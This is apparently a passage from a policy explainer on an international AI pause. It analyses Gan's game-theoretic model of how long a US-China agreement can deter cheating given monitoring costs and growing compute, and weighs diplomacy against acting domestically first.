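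Inspectors have to uncover a secret programme quickly, because in this model it is too late to respond once the follower has drawn level. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up, inspectors who take 31 months on average to uncover a programme have the required 32 per cent chance of doing so in time. If it needs only six, they have to work twice as fast, at twice the cost. Neither government will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains from pausing rather than racing. At the price Gan assumes, an agreement is therefore possible only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up.

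The time the follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks during the pause, even while both countries comply. In the model, both go on doubling their computing power every six months. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but a country that starts cheating later has more chips to do it with. After 12 months of pausing, the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after 24 months only 5.7. From month 18.9, deterring cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

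The date depends heavily on the price of monitoring and on how fast a country can restart its programme after discovering cheating:

| Price of monitoring | Restart at once | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Gan's assumption | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Gan's assumption | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never possible | Never possible | Never possible |

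With monitoring at half price and an immediate restart, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of Gan's 36-month pause, the last point his model covers. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies and doesn't show cooperation breaking down.

Governments could also prolong cooperation in other ways. If the agreement commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, pausing becomes safer and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If computing power doubled every three months, cooperation would end sooner, at month 10.9. The clause in MIRI's draft that lets the Council limit chip production would delay the end.

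The closer the rivals are, the less time they have before the follower catches up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but models six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, no agreement could start at the price Gan assumes, though one could at half that price. An American lead therefore makes a mutual pause easier to keep, so people who want a pause have a reason to care about the lead too.

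### What the result depends on

Gan chose the values and the price of monitoring as illustrations, and no evidence determines them. He assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that letting foreigners into a data centre costs money but reveals no secrets. He also counts being overtaken as a defeat, although by his own numbers a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower overtook it would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader. If growing computing power shortens that time too, cooperation might last only until month 12.4.

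A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but one that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. Someone who thinks one secret project could kill everyone would want much better odds. To cut a cheater's chance of escaping detection to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to do six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times the most either country would pay for.

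The result also depends on how dangerous the two governments think a race would be. The values in the game are based on a 40 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, but in Gan's main scenario the figure is 80 per cent. A government that believed the higher figure would rather keep waiting than race, and its rival would know that. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If governments put the risk of a race at 28 per cent, an agreement is worth so little to them that it lasts almost no time.

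If advocates convince both governments that a race would be fatal, they strengthen the reason to sign an agreement but weaken the threat that enforces it, which is to restart research. MIRI's Article XII avoids this problem because a government can destroy a rival's data centre without restarting its own research, but that risks war.

Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as 18.9 months. The comparison is rough, since Gan's pause begins when AI has just automated software engineering and Plan A's begins much later. Still, a five-year pause would probably need cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or a limit on new chips.

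### When domestic rules raise global risk

Gan also estimates what happens if the leader restricts its own companies while the follower keeps racing. The result depends heavily on the kind of rule and on whether the danger ends when the first country completes the race, as it might if the winner used its AI to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere.

| Leader's policy | Global catastrophe risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish the race |
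|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 97% |
| A quarter of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 5% of computing power for development and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause at the start, spent on safety | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling cuts the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65 per cent, and the rule about older models cuts it to 68 per cent. But both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, and the world then faces two very dangerous programmes at once. Gan's assumption that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's raises the risk further.

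Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help train its successors, a rule similar to the one about older models. Gan's result shows that a rule can look good for one country but be bad for the world, though not that this wait would do harm. Officials should therefore consider how rivals will behave before they adopt a rule.

If both countries finish the race, most of these policies achieve little, and so does a mutual pause without further terms. A 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7 per cent risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but 79 per cent if it doesn't, because the second country eventually completes its own programme with weaker safety research. An agreement would therefore have to improve safety in both countries as well as slow them down.

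### The diplomatic record

China's foreign ministry rejected the September calls for pacing, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, doubts that this position is permanent. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, he attributes the reaction partly to fear that America wants to contain China's economy. He thinks China's position may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. He is less confident about the inspections, because the science of verification is "nascent" and nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Gan's model assumes that governments can buy as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for.

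Singer's colleague Anton Leicht sees obstacles in Washington as well. Companies would first have to agree on what pacing means and how to check it. The government would then have to turn their standard into law before trying to extend it abroad. Leicht wrote that Trump had shown no interest and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, though he wrote this before the Democratic gains in November.

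Later in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Talks don't limit AI by themselves, but MIRI's staged path to its treaty also starts with modest steps, so it can be used to measure their progress. In the first stage, the two governments make a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin tracking chips. In the second, they tell each other every year where their data centres are and what their most important systems can do, and give notice of large training runs. They negotiate limits and try out inspections only in the third. The dialogue would start to matter for a pause if it led to the second-stage exchanges, because inspectors need a list of data centres to check.

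Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. The treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987 allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile sites, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons. But the United States left the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. Such agreements are also rare. Coe and Vaynman, whose research Gan cites, say this is because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. That would apply to AI, because inspections would reveal where a country keeps its chips, and a rival could use that information to target them with missiles.

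An AI treaty would also have to work better than most arms control treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and North Korea left. By MIRI's reasoning, a treaty on superintelligence would fail completely if even one country built it.

### Whether to act at home first

One argument for starting with a domestic restriction is that it would show the government believes its own warnings about AI. Chinese officials can dismiss American warnings as a trick to hold China back, because issuing them requires no sacrifice. They would find that harder if the United States had made a real sacrifice by restricting its own companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals ease off when a firm commits to slowing down, which gives this argument some support if governments can make such commitments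 believable.

The argument from expertise is stronger, because officials who have never audited an American data centre will struggle to audit a Chinese one. Singer expects verification tools to be useful for both domestic and international rules, and MIRI recommends that governments pay for trial inspections and set up teams to assess models now. In any case, an AI treaty would require domestic law in the United States, just as Congress had to pass an act before the Chemical Weapons Convention bound American companies.

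The argument against stopping first is that it leaves a country with less to offer. China would get the safety benefit of an American halt without giving anything in return. It could also use the halt to narrow the gap. By the simpler formula in Gan's model, which leaves out the growth of computing power, a leader that lets its capability gap shrink by half before signing an agreement cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about eight, only slightly more than the 6.9 months the agreement needs. If the halt went on until China drew level, the two countries could keep an agreement in his model only if neither could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

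Someone who cares only about catastrophe may at first see little difference between a mutual pause and a pause by the leader alone. In Gan's main case, the risk is 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and 27 per cent if the pause is mutual. But the leader's lead runs out after a year, while a mutual pause can continue, and after three years it reduces the risk to 2.3 per cent.

These arguments apply to different restrictions. Reporting rules, chip records and outside evaluators barely reduce the American lead and give officials information they need, so the government loses little by introducing them before it negotiates. A long halt is better used as something to bargain with. Congress could pass one that took effect only when China accepted the same limits, which would send a weaker signal than pausing first but would preserve the lead during the talks. The bill by Sanders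 and Casar starts with an American pause, so the lead would shrink during the talks and Chinese negotiators would have a reason to delay, unless they had come to fear superintelligence as much as Sanders does.
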